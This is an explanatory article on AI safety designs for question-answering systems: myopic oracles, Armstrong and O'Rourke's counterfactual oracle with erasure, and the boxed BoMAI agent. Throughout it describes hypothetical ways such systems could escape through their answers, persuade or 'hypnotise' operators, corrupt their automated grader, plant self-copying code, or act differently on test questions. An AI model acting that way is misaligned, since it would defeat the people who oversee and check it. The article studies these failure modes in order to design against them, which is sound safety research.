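# Myopic oracles and predictors whose answers contain agents or self-executing code

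## What a short-sighted question-answerer is, and how its answers can act later

A myopic oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and optimizes only the score of its current answer. AI safety researchers became interested in the idea because it might let people get useful work from a machine far more capable than they are without giving it a reason to plan against them. But an answer can keep having effects long after its score is final.

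Suppose a delivery company asks such a system for a program that plans its drivers' routes. A testing machine runs the program on a hundred days of old orders, compares the mileage with what the drivers drove, and gives it a final score within the hour. The company then uses the program to plan routes for new orders over the next eight years, and nothing the program does in that time can change the score.

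An *oracle* is an AI system whose only intended way of affecting the world is answering questions. A *predictor* is a system trained to forecast a quantity, a text or an event, and scored on the accuracy of its forecasts. Many proposals concern systems that are both.

An *episode* runs from the question until the score for its answer is final. It lasts an hour in the delivery case, but it can be longer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions a question about a company's stock price three months ahead. If the score depends on that price, the episode lasts three months, and traders who read the forecast have that long to move the price.

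A system has *answer-level myopia* if its choices depend only on the expected score of its present answer. Such a system has no preference between two route-planning programs with the same expected score, even if one would bankrupt the company in its third year, after the score is final. The definition doesn't limit what the system knows, so it may model the next fifty years in detail and use that model to answer the question.

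An answer is *active*, as the term is used here, if it keeps having effects after someone releases it. Running code is the clearest example, but the design of an agent, a plan that people carry out and a persuasive message also qualify. The category has no sharp boundary, since even a single number changes what its reader does next. Roughly, an answer is more active the more its content determines what happens afterwards. A program that runs a warehouse leaves the owner very little to decide, so it is much more active than a solvent's boiling point, which leaves almost everything to the chemist who asked for it.

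### Why oracles looked safer, and why that was not enough

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future by goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they examined a restricted case, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

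Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons for optimism about oracles. An AI without access to a manufacturing base has far fewer ways to escape physically. A safe oracle is also much simpler to specify, because its builders can leave out their values, which take a lot of describing. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would all differ. But the groups would agree that a safe oracle was an AI that stayed in its box and answered questions accurately. Armstrong used Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object) as a rough yardstick, and estimated that safe general AI would be many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he said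 readers needn't take this too literally.

This argument seems right, but it only addresses how hard the oracle is to specify. The system that wrote the delivery program could stay in its box and answer with perfect accuracy while the program did damage for eight years. The definition all those groups would agree on doesn't cover what an answer does once it is outside the box. Armstrong recognized part of this problem, noting that owners could use an oracle destructively and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves.

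Armstrong's main worry was social engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had played a boxed AI against human gatekeepers, each of whom stood to gain $10 by keeping him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but there is little reason to expect a much more capable system to do worse than Yudkowsky did. Armstrong also described two dangers that don't depend on persuading a gatekeeper. The oracle could provide brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw, which would in effect be an active answer. Or it could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off.

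One precaution he discussed was to ask only questions that humans could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively test a random sample of the answers. Testers must pick the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that can tell which questions are tests may answer them differently. Checking a thousand answers would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness. This works well for answers whose faults show up under testing, but for a program that misbehaves only in its third year of use, the test would have to last three years or reproduce whatever triggers the fault.

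Armstrong and O'Rourke later formalised the pessimistic case in a small model, in which an oracle chooses a single output to maximise its reward. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one leads to the oracle's release and brings the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle picks that one. Perfect boxing doesn't prevent this, because the oracle escapes through its answer. They deliberately assume the worst, because a design that is safe under this assumption doesn't depend on anyone's guess about how gullible the operators are.

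Myopia was meant to remove an agent's motive to deceive. A myopic agent puts no weight on later rewards, so it never gives a worse answer now to earn more later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents deception as a trade of this kind. *Reduced instrumental incentives*, a wiki entry on the same forum, describes a wider hope that an agent concerned only with the current question would have no reason to gather influence or resources for later ends.

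Armstrong and O'Rourke point out another, more practical reason. If the oracle's reward depended on many questions together, it might give a series of answers that were each safe alone but dangerous in combination.

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, in which developers reward only the present step, from myopic cognition, in which the trained system weighs only the present step. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition, but it isn't sufficient, and researchers still dispute how much even myopic cognition would guarantee. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still builds on myopia to make agents corrigible, meaning that they don't resist changes to their goals. The method gives the agent an option to reject an update without penalty, then has it myopically optimise the value predicted if it rejects the update, though it doesn't actually reject it.

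### Three routes to an active answer

A system with answer-level myopia has no stake in what the delivery program does in its third year. It can still produce active answers, and it can get there by three routes:

- *Swaying*: the answer raises its own score by influencing the person who reads it or the person who grades it.
- *Forecasting*: the answer is an accurate forecast of something that an agent wrote.
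- *Request*: the user asked for an active thing, and the system supplied it.

An oracle can sway outcomes without lying. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a toy example with fictional companies whose investors and customers react to the oracle's published profit forecasts. If a company would have earned *b* with no forecast, and the oracle announces *p*, the company earns 0.7*b* + 0.6*p*. For a company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the forecast misses by 1.8. An oracle scored against the company's actual profit will therefore look for a forecast that comes true once people have read it. Solving *p* = 0.7*b* + 0.6*p* gives *p* = 1.75*b*, or 10.5 here. If the oracle announces 10.5, it gets a perfect score, and its forecast has raised the company's profit by three quarters.

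In this example only one number is self-fulfilling, so the oracle has no choice, but answers in ordinary language leave it much more room. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to become true. With enough freedom of phrasing, it may well choose wording that makes the answer come true. The problem is worst for warnings, because people ask about future risks in order to prevent them. A warning that helps them do so turns out false, so the oracle's objective favors other answers.

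An answer can also influence the person who grades it. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda is persuaded by it and gives the plan high approval. The system gains only that approval, and its episode ends there. But the supervisor stays persuaded, and if the novel is published, it will persuade other readers too. A short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the persuasion raises the system's approval within the episode.

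A predictor can produce an answer that influences people without trying to influence anyone. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, which announced the winners of a competition for good questions to put to oracles, reports that the best suggestions for one oracle design were ways to speed up difficult human work. The oracle would tell people what they would have achieved had they done the work themselves. For example, a laboratory might ask a predictor for the text of a paper it will publish in five years. If people write that paper, the laboratory gets its own work early. But if by then a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, writes the laboratory's papers, the most accurate forecast is that AI's text, including anything it put there to influence readers or get them to run code. A more accurate predictor would reproduce that text more faithfully.

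The same dependence shows up in imitation. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the standard example of a myopic agent that imitates a human, and the case for that agent's safety assumes that the human would take only safe actions. Myopia keeps the agent from imitating badly now to make its later task easier, but it doesn't make the human's actions any safer to imitate.

The delivery program is an example of the request route, and so is a contest entry by James Miller. In his example, researchers had recorded the treatments and survival times of 100 mice with various cancers. The oracle was to write a program that reads a plain-language description of a mouse, its cancer and its treatment, and estimates how long the mouse would live. An automated checker would test the program on the 100 real mice, and the score would depend on how accurate the estimates were and how short the program was. Miller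 said he included shortness to stop the oracle from submitting itself as the program. An oracle that can read a description and estimate survival would do the job very well, so without a penalty for length, a top-scoring answer could be a working copy of the oracle, which the laboratory would then install on its computers.

This can happen without persuasion or deception. The user wants something that runs, so a remedy that stopped the answer from acting would also remove the user's reason for asking. But requested code can also sway people. If a human reviewer grades the code by reading it, the system can gain by writing comments that make the code look more careful than it is.

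The remedies differ for each problem. An oracle that must pick its answer from a short list of company names can't output a program or another AI's essay, which prevents most of the trouble from forecasting and requests. It can still sway people. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that predicting a certain stock will rise may prompt investors to bid up the price. Their other design removes the incentive to sway readers by rewarding the oracle only in randomly chosen cases where no human sees the answer. But it doesn't stop the oracle from forecasting the laboratory's paper when a misaligned AI is going to write it, because the forecast is just as accurate when nobody reads it. Miller put his question about the mice to this kind of oracle and still had to add the penalty for length.

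## Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The oracle in the company example announced 10.5 because its score depended on a profit that its own forecast had helped to produce. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle scored on accuracy also gains from any other answer that makes the world more predictable, even if the answer doesn't fulfil itself. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but also any reason to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids both problems because it is scored only on a small random share of its answers, and nobody ever reads those.

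### The protocol and its score

Suppose an investor asks what a share will cost in three months. The episode runs as follows:

1. The oracle receives the question and commits to a number, *o*.
2. A random device, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides whether an *erasure event* occurs. The probability is small, say one in a hundred.
3. If erasure occurs, the machine locks the answer away from every human. Three months later an automated system looks up the actual price, *F*, in a source that the builders chose in advance, scores the answer and ends the episode.
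4. If erasure doesn't occur, the machine gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then does the investor read the answer.

A message that persuades the investor to free the oracle earns no reward under these rules, because the reward is already fixed at zero whenever the investor reads the message.

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E S(F, o)

where E is the erasure event, I_E equals 1 if erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. More generally, any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* yields such a rule:

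S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

Geometrically, the score is the height at *F* of the line tangent to the curve of *g* at *o*. Because the tangent is straight, the oracle's expected score is the tangent's height at *m*, the expected value of *F*. A convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch it, so the tangent that is highest at *m* is the one that touches the curve there. The best answer is therefore *o* = *m*. If *g*(*o*) = *o*², the score is minus the squared error plus *F*², a term that an unread answer can't affect.

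The factor I_E makes the reward zero in every world where somebody reads the answer, so the oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure. This means *m* is the expectation of *F* given erasure. Nobody has seen *o* in those worlds, so changing *o* doesn't change *m*, as it would if the oracle were scored on answers that people read.

The argument also holds only if the random draw is independent of the answer. If the reward is minus the squared error, a scored answer gets zero or less and a read answer gets exactly zero, so an oracle that could make erasure less likely would gain by doing so. The design therefore can't let staff skim the answers and send only the suspicious ones to the grader, because an oracle would then do better with answers that look innocent to the staff, and would again have a motive to sway a reader.

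The owner can use the same reward for several questions at once by adding up their scores within one erasure event. Instead of an average, the owner can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability, then score the stated probability according to whether that outcome happens. If *g* is increasing as well as convex, the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome and reporting its probability honestly. For example, with *g*(*o*) = *o*², an outcome with probability 0.6 has an expected score of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an outcome with probability 0.3.

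### Forecasting a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on their 26 fictional companies, whose baseline profits, earned when no forecast is published, run from 0 to 25. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profit of whichever company they named. When a forecast was erased, the company earned its baseline profit. Otherwise its profit shifted with the published forecast, by the same formula as before. The network learned only from the episodes in which the forecast was erased.

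The network's error fell to zero on the unread episodes but not on the read ones. When the trained network outputs the baseline *b* and people read it, they react and the company earns 1.3*b*, so the forecast misses by 0.3*b*. The average of *b*² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error on read answers tends to 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. The largest miss is for the most profitable company, which earns 32.5 after a forecast of 25.

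Readers therefore get a forecast that is wrong about their world, and more wrong the more people react to it. The forecast still raises profits by 30%, compared with 75% for the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, but the scoring doesn't select it for its influence. A reader who knew the formula could multiply the forecast by 1.3 and get the right profit, provided they kept the corrected figure to themselves, but real markets have no such formula.

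The experiment illustrates the derivation more than it tests the design's safety. The network had no model of its readers and no way to escape, so it couldn't have manipulated anyone under any scoring rule. But the experiment does help show that forecasts can become self-fulfilling without deliberate manipulation. If someone had repeatedly refitted the same kind of network to the profits that followed its published forecasts, the forecasts could have drifted. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network would forecast 6 and the profit would be 7.8. It would then forecast 7.8 and the profit would be 8.88, and both would keep rising until they settled at 10.5. Erasure prevents both this drift and deliberate steering.

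Erasure also removes the penalty for a warning that works. A counterfactual oracle can forecast that a dam will fail in March, because it is scored on what happens when the engineers never see the forecast. If they read it and save the dam, the oracle's score doesn't suffer. But they can't learn from the forecast whether their repair will hold, because it assumes they were never warned.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, instead assumes that someone reads the answer. He argues that influence can't be the problem in itself, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it. The problem is that many different forecasts may each hold true once announced, and any rule for choosing among them gives the system a way to steer events. Heitzig's oracle removes the choice by reporting a set of values instead of a single one. Erasure also removes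 it, since there is only one expectation given erasure, but the answer then describes a world that the reader isn't in.

### Random selection as a training method

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was working on a closely related design before Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper appeared. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, describes his grant project on "counterfactual human oversight", in which a system's behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved. In Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. The coin comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time, and when it does, the machine consults a human. Whichever way the coin falls, the machine predicts what the human would say on heads and uses the prediction in its decision.

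At that rate, a fleet of machines making ten million decisions a day would need about a hundred human verdicts a day. Because the verdict can arrive long after the decision, the human can also spend hours on a case the machine had to decide in seconds. Christiano thought that if a machine predicts people well, the predicted human might be better than a real one in the loop.

His follow-up, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, applies the idea to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The examples may go out of date, or contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. Christiano proposes continuing to train the system on a random subset of live cases, chosen only after it has made its decisions. A system that can't predict which cases will be chosen can't behave differently on them, so if it behaves well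 on those, it should behave well on the rest.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) combines the two proposals. Dai interprets an erasure event as marking an episode for training. The oracle learns by supervised learning, in which a training program compares each output with a correct label. Researchers who train a network to recognise cats can assume that the output won't affect the label, because somebody labelled the photographs beforehand. A share price three months ahead doesn't exist yet, and the oracle's output could affect it, so the machine has to isolate the output until the price is known. People may see the question in the meantime, but not the answer. The oracle keeps learning so that it can adjust as the world changes. Dai warns that an oracle built with the techniques of the time might perform very badly,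 possibly in a malign way, while it was still adjusting.

Christiano's guarantee is valuable, but it covers only the answers, not their effects. The company network can't distinguish scored episodes from read ones, so it answers identically in both, yet its mean squared error is zero when scored and 19.1 when read. Random sampling is also weak against rare failures. Suppose an oracle gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million, and its owners ask it 100,000 questions with an erasure rate of 1%. The chance that a disastrous answer reaches a reader is roughly one in ten, but the chance that one reaches the grader is only about one in a thousand.

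Christiano and Dai also differ on what happens when the system predicts a human imperfectly. Christiano expected a weak predictor to make errors that a human overseer would have caught, but not to fail by having different preferences from the overseer. Dai worried that an approximate prediction of a human could in effect predict a human-like agent with non-human values. Christiano's view seems right if the errors have no consistent bias, but a consistent bias is hard to distinguish from a difference in preferences. For example, a predictor that consistently underestimates how much the overseer minds breaking the law will make the decisions of someone who minds it less.

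### How often to erase, and what to ask

The erasure rate hardly matters in the derivation, because it multiplies every expected reward by the same positive constant. A perfect reward-maximiser gives the same answer at one in ten as at one in a billion. But the rate does matter for a system that has to learn. At one in a hundred, a system that answers one question a day for an investor gets three or four scores a year, each three months late. Raising the rate speeds up the learning but withholds more answers from the people who asked.

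Christiano gives two reasons for keeping the rate above zero in his version. The predictor needs training data, and a human who steps in once a century may have forgotten what they are supposed to do. He considers the second reason a weak constraint, because one person could oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day. A more capable predictor needs less data. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can foresee an objection to dropping them without having watched anyone drop a box. Weaker systems may have to consult the human regularly, though many similar machines can share the data. An owner could reasonably start with frequent erasures, or with training on old questions, and cut the rate once the scores are good.

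The choice of question matters more than the rate, because a machine has to grade the answer without help from anyone who has read it. Share prices and published statistics are suitable. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a harder case is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer carefully only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure and the result reaches the grader. If a hospital runs the trial only when the oracle recommends it, there will be no result to score an erased answer against. The hospital therefore has to commit to the trial before it knows whether it will get an answer, and if the trial is expensive, this may be the largest cost of the arrangement.

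An owner also loses some answers that matter. If one answer in a hundred is withheld, the engineers miss one dam warning in a hundred. They are then no worse off than without an oracle, but they know an answer existed, and the obvious thing to do is ask again.

### Why nobody may ask again

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking another oracle the same question after an erasure, and the company example shows why. Suppose the machine erases a forecast for the company whose baseline is 6, and the owners then ask another oracle. A further erasure is unlikely, so the public will probably read the new forecast of 6, and the company will earn 7.8. An oracle that foresees this will answer about 7.8 from the start. That forecast is accurate if its own answer goes unread and a replacement is published, but the owners wanted to know the profit when no oracle's answer influences it.

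The problem gets worse if the owners are more persistent. The original oracle's answer rises to about 8.9 if they are prepared to ask a third time, and to about 9.5 if they are prepared to ask a fourth. If they will keep asking until they receive an answer, it reaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast they adopted erasure to avoid.

The oracle's answer depends on what it predicts the owners will do, so a rule against asking again works only if the oracle predicts that they will obey it. The owners would have to be willing to leave an urgent question unanswered, which would be hard for an investor with money at stake and harder for the engineers at the dam.

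The owners may also be unable to fix the problem alone. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups who each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the same market, with separate random draws. When one group's answer is hidden, the public can still read the others. Each oracle then trains on outcomes that the other oracles have influenced, even if the oracles never coordinate. A shared random draw would hide all the answers at once, but rival firms would have to agree on when to go without forecasts.

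### The grader as a target

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim safety only if the automated grader isn't vulnerable to manipulation. This is a large condition, and they don't assume the worst about the grader as they do about the human readers.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, pointed out under Dai's post that the grader is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, and that what it computes isn't causally independent of the oracle's predictions. An output that corrupted the grader could score as well as an accurate one. Turner argued that just making the grader very hard to hack has the same problems as boxing, because the owners are still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them.

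Dai asked whether the danger was comparable, since the machine could keep the output in a memory buffer with minimal processing, get the label independently, and calculate a simple distance between the two. This is a good reply for share prices, because a program that subtracts one fixed-length number from another offers far less to exploit than a human reader does. The reply is weaker for more complex answers. To score Miller's program about the mice, the grader has to run code that the oracle wrote, so the oracle can act inside the grader before the score is final.

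Christiano argued instead that gradient descent won't optimise for hacking the grader. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes a network's internal numbers in whatever direction would have brought its output closer to the recorded label. The calculation treats the label as fixed, so ordinary supervised training doesn't reinforce the network for having changed it. Christiano accepted that an oracle which did hack its way to a perfect score would stop receiving corrections, but the same is true of any system that tampers with its own training. He thought the problem belonged under inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on.

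Dai distinguished an oracle that tries to bring its answer close to the actual label from one that tries to make the grader report a small error. The two behave identically in every episode without hacking, so the owners can't tell from the scores which one they have. At first Dai thought that getting the first kind would fully answer Turner. Then he noticed that it could also reduce its error by changing the label, for instance by breaking out of its box and moving the share price. The owners would need an oracle that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about its claim that reward hacking couldn't happen.

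Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of system is answering. Armstrong and O'Rourke's model assumes an oracle that will pick any output that maximises its reward. For such an oracle, Turner is right that the derivation holds only if the grader is sound. If the oracle is a network that has learned to make close guesses and doesn't search for ways to raise its score, Christiano's reply applies, and most of the pressure on the grader is gone. Training, not the erasure protocol, determines which kind of oracle the owners get.

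Even an oracle that never tampers with anything depends on its data source. Dai describes an oracle that predicts a hostile AI or government will control its training signal by the time its answer is scored. The best-scoring answer is then whatever the hostile party will enter as the truth, and that party can choose an entry that harms the oracle's present user. In another version, the oracle believes it is in a simulation whose operators will alter the signal at a particular moment. Shorter episodes reduce the first danger because a hostile party has less time to seize the source. They help less with the second, which depends on where the oracle believes it is.

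### What erasure leaves in the answer

If the grader is sound and the oracle optimizes only its score, erasure removes the oracle's incentive to sway the reader. Given two equally accurate answers, it has no incentive to choose or avoid the more persuasive one. This hardly matters for a share price, because only one number is best.

When an oracle predicts a document, the most accurate answer may itself be harmful, as with the laboratory's paper that a misaligned AI is going to write. Erasure could even make such an author somewhat more likely. The oracle forecasts a world in which the laboratory didn't get the answer, so the laboratory in that world lacks any help the answer would have given it in controlling its AI systems.

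## Keeping the reader in a sealed room until the score is fixed

Under erasure, a machine must grade the answers, because no person may read an answer that is graded. This excludes questions that need a human judge, such as whether a research plan is promising. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, in which a person reads and grades the answers but stays in a sealed room until the grades are final.

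### Inside the room

The operator sits in a room with one door and a computer running BoMAI. Each turn, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of turns. The operator can press a button to leave early, in which case BoMAI gets zero reward for every remaining turn. The door opens only after the episode has ended.

BoMAI chooses its text to maximise the total reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final. It therefore gains nothing by changing the outside world in one way rather than another, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *unambitious*. The definition covers only the outside world, so an unambitious BoMAI may still try to influence the operator in the room.

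An early version of the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), appeared on an AI safety forum, with cash prizes for good criticism. In the discussion there, Cohen proposed a glass box inside two concrete shells, with vacuums between the layers. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, would surround the structure. If the pressure in either vacuum rose, the computer's memory would be wiped and explosives would destroy the whole thing. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the fuller journal version, says a nation or a large company could afford a similar room.

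The penalty for leaving early can distort answers. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI scores higher by answering no, because a yes would make the operator leave the room. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can grade without leaving.

### How BoMAI learns, and when it asks for help

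BoMAI starts with an enormous collection of *world-models*, programs that predict what the operator will type in response to each possible output, and gives each model a starting weight. After every turn, it updates the weights using Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. At the start of an episode, BoMAI takes the model with the highest weight and finds the plan that has the highest expected reward in that episode, according to that model. If several plans tie, it picks one arbitrarily.

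A model can predict the results of BoMAI's usual behaviour well and still be wrong about everything BoMAI hasn't tried, so BoMAI also has to explore. Letting it choose its own experiments would be dangerous. Cohen wrote that an insatiably curious agent would have to try killing everyone, just to check that it wasn't "a weird cheat code". BoMAI instead hands over some whole episodes to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses its outputs. The probability that it does so is

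p = min{1, η × IG}

where IG is the information it expects to gain from an episode under the mentor's control, and η is a constant that the builders choose. The information gain measures how far BoMAI expects its weights to shift, both over world-models and over theories of how the mentor behaves.

BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and *p* falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of *p*² over all episodes is finite, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but present this as speculation. Nobody could build BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, but Cohen and colleagues hope the design will inform practical systems later.

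### Why memory carries a penalty

The sealed room prevents outside events from affecting the current episode's rewards. But BoMAI acts on its world-model, and a model can fit all the evidence while wrongly predicting that outside events affect those rewards.

A world-model could treat the reward as the number the operator types (the *operator model*) or as the number that ends up in the computer's memory (the *stored-number model*). If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit every past episode equally well. But a BoMAI that planned with the stored-number model might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that overwrites the stored reward with a higher one.

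Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such models by limiting their memory. Each world-model is a program that must output its predicted rewards during the episode, when it may use only ℓ cells of memory. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. The operator model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then use the unlimited memory to compute what happened there. The stored-number model has to compute what the operator will do outside before it can output the reward, so it must fit that computation into the ℓ cells.

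A model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of cells it needs and β is between 0 and 1. With β at one half, every extra cell halves the weight. If the stored-number model needs 20 more cells than the operator model and is otherwise equal, it starts with about a millionth of the operator model's weight. As long as the two make the same predictions about what actually happens, the evidence doesn't change that ratio.

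### The theorem and what it assumes

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its rewards match some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. An agent is unambitious if it plans with a benign model. Their safety theorem is that, as β shrinks towards zero, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. It rests on these assumptions:

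- *Prior support*: the true world-model is somewhere in BoMAI's collection, and the mentor's true way of behaving is among the theories it considers.
- *Space requirements*: any model that predicts almost perfectly but isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- *Physical security*: nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

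The proof starts from the fact that BoMAI's leading model eventually predicts almost perfectly. If β is small enough, the leading model very probably also ends up using no more memory than the true model. By the space assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would need more memory than the true model, so the leading model must be benign.

The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes this takes or a value of β that is small enough. A very small β penalizes memory use more heavily, which lowers the true model's starting weight because that model needs memory too. BoMAI then needs more evidence before it relies on that model.

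### Evidence for the memory assumption

Most of the safety case depends on the space assumption, so Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, as it stood in September 2019. For each task, they picked the above-median agent with the smallest neural network. They used the width of its widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels.

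This gave ten tasks. The network was 8 units wide for a pendulum with 3 state variables, 64 for a lunar lander with 8, and 400 for a two-legged walker with 24. Width clearly tended to increase with the number of variables, but unevenly. A harder version of the walking task also had 24 variables but used a network 1,600 units wide, and a car task with only 2 variables used 20 units, more than the pendulum.

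The paper calls this evidence preliminary. It seems a very weak test of the assumption, since programmers choose a network's width for many reasons, and these networks learned to control their environments, not necessarily to model them. The assumption also compares a room with the same room plus part of the outside world, whereas the ten tasks are mostly unrelated. The paper suggests comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it as the next step, but reports finding no data of that kind. A model whose rewards match nothing recognisable is also not benign, so the assumption has to cover those models too, and the leaderboard provides no evidence about them.

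### Trouble before the limit, and doubts about the room

The largest prize on the forum, $120, went to Dai for arguing that the world-model with the highest weight might be a simulated universe containing an intelligent being that wants to influence ours. The being would predict the operator accurately until its model had the highest weight, then change its predictions so that BoMAI output something harmful. Dai was responding to an earlier version that penalised slow models, and Cohen replaced that penalty with the memory penalty before the AAAI paper appeared. It isn't obvious that the new penalty excludes the being, which could do its thinking between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised.

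One commenter observed that such a model loses weight each time it predicts wrongly, so it can cause trouble only a finite number of times. The theorem still allows any finite number of harmful episodes, and one could be enough. Cohen and colleagues admit that their claims about the period before the limit are informal. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could also demonstrate this repeatedly. Their reply is plausible for plans BoMAI would have to invent itself, but Dai's simulated being would already have its own.

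One commenter also doubted that the room could hold a superintelligent system, because there may be physical channels that nobody knows about. Another objection was that BoMAI stays safe only while persuading the operator is its easiest way to high reward, so training operators to resist persuasion would make escape more attractive. Cohen replied that BoMAI is safe because it has no use for the outside world, but agreed that the objection would hold if the room weren't secure.

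### What the operator can still be talked into

BoMAI can gain a great deal by persuading the operator, whose opinion determines its reward, whereas an oracle under erasure gains nothing by persuading anyone. Dai put the chance above 90% that, with long enough episodes and answers, BoMAI's best strategy is hypnosis or something like it, such as convincing the operator of a world view that calls for generosity towards the AI.

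BoMAI's reward does not depend on whether the operator spreads that world view after leaving. Dai worried that it might spread anyway and do lasting damage to humanity's prospects. Cohen answered that catastrophe would be a surprising side effect, and that surprising things don't usually happen unless something is optimising for them. That is a fair presumption in general, but it is weaker here, because someone devoted to an idea may well want to pass it on.

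He also suggested a second operator who watches for signs of hypnosis and can end the episode. If that failed, the owners could adjust the design and try again. Dai objected that every new attempt is another chance to hit on a catastrophic form of persuasion.

Christiano pointed out that even without hypnosis, the design selects for answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are good. Cohen and colleagues accept this and suggest asking for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next, so that the operators become better judges. But the argument against it is also optimised to convince, so the operators may need a reply to it, then a reply to that reply. Dai thought the number of episodes could grow exponentially.

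The journal version describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. One puts two AI systems in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces the reward with a measure of how well BoMAI's text helps the operator predict events. This system would do best by giving the operator accurate beliefs, at least about the kinds of events it expects to be tested on.

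The sealed room and erasure therefore suit different questions. Erasure works for a share-price forecast that can't be scored for three months, since an operator can't reasonably stay in the room that long. When the operator can judge an answer on the spot, as with a research plan, the sealed room lets BoMAI learn from every answer instead of one in a hundred.

### When the operator leaves with a program

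Suppose the delivery company's operator asks BoMAI for the route-planning program, tests it in the room on old orders, enters a reward, and then carries the program out on a disk. If the assumptions hold and BoMAI has been through enough episodes, BoMAI very probably chose the program using a model in which nothing the program does outside the room can affect the reward. So BoMAI had no incentive to add a hidden function that would gather money or computing power for its own later use.

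The program may still be unsafe to run, because the theorem covers the model BoMAI plans with, not the behaviour of the programs BoMAI writes. Like any system with answer-level myopia, BoMAI has no preference between a sound program and a ruinous one that earn the same reward. If the ruinous program does slightly better on the old orders, BoMAI will pick it. The best-scoring program could also contain an agent with goals about the outside world, even though BoMAI has none.

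A forum commenter suggested that BoMAI might hide code in a long answer to make copies of itself outside the room. Cohen replied that he saw no connection between this and maximising the current episode's reward, and he was right about the motive. A subtler objection was that the released code might rerun the same episode many times with high rewards, so that BoMAI, unsure which run it was in, would expect more reward. Cohen granted that a world-model could represent this. But the operator would have to leave the room before the reruns could happen, so such a world-model resembles the stored-number model, and in the published design the memory penalty would have to exclude it too.

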